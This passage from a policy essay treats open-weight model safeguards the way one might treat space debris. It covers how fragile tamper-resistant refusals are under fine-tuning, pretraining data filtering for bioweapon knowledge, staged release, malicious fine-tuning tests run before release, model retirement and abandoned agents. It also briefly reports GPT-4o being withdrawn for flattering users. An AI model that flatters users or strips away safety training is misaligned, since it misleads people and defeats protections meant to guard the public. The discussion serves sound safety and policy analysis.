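Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with mixed results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested methods that their inventors had described as resistant to tampering. Small changes in how the tests were run made the protection look much weaker. A developer's report that a safeguard survived one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard is durable.

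Removing the hazardous material before training gave more durable protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several fairly small models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtered models remained poor at the hazardous subject through much more hostile fine-tuning than earlier methods could withstand, with no noticeable loss of general ability. This is the nearest thing in AI to a low orbit. Users cannot switch the protection off, because the model never learned the material, and deployers benefit even if they know nothing about it.

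The comparison has limits. In the experiment, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it, and an agent with a search tool can find such information itself. The models were also much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, so the result may not hold for those. Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is mostly the knowledge needed to write or repair one. Filtering it out would make the model much less useful to programmers.

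Filtering also has to happen before training, so it depends on a handful of developers rather than the thousands of people who adapt their models. That makes it a good target for rules, though they work less well when the developer is abroad and unwilling to comply. Officials can sometimes act on the data itself, as when China's 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets that broke its rules.

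### Releasing in stages

A developer who is unsure whether a model is safe to release can delay publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four versions of increasing size between February and November while researchers looked for misuse. A developer today could instead first offer a model over the internet, watch what people try to do with it, and publish the weights some months later.

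Developers can also test how dangerous an attacker could make a model before they release it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible at hazardous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The altered models still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open-weight models could already do, which helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. The company was judging its own product, but it was right to assess the model as a malicious user would alter it, not as delivered.

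Delaying a model's release helps only until a rival publishes an equally capable one, so staged release is most useful for the most capable models. A small developer whose model is no better than those already available gains almost nothing by holding it back, and a rule that made every developer wait would mainly delay harmless work.

### Retiring a model

Satellite operators have to plan for the end of a mission, and providers of hosted models can do the same quite easily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. European officials will also be able to force providers to withdraw systems, since the Digital Omnibus anticipates decisions to withdraw or recall them. Entries in the EU database will show whether a system is still on sale.

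Withdrawing a model causes problems for people who depend on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers. A clinic that has tested one model on its letters must also test the replacement, and it has no say in the date. A reasonable end-of-life rule would require providers to give long notice of ordinary retirements but let them withdraw a model at once if it proves dangerous.

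Nobody can retire released weights in this way. Copies keep working without the developer, and modified versions contain the original under new names. A developer could add an expiry date to the software that runs the model, but users could run the weights with other software. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Other people had copies, and someone soon posted one on the same site.

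A developer can still warn users, publish a repaired version and end the licence. These steps work on businesses that read notices and fear lawsuits. Hosting sites can make a faulty model harder to find, which protects new users. For the remaining copies, protection has to be built in before release, which is the strongest reason for filtering.

Small deployers also have an end-of-life problem, which gets less attention. A student project or failed start-up can leave an agent running with a working password and a payment card after everyone has moved on, which is the closest thing in AI to a dead satellite. Twenty of the 30 products in the 2025 index documented a way to pause or stop an agent, but four that act on their own did not, and on some business platforms users could only stop every agent at once. Stop controls also don't help if nobody is left to use them. Passwords that expire unless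 renewed, and spending limits that run out, would stop an abandoned agent without any action by its owner, much as drag brings down a cubesat that stopped working years before.
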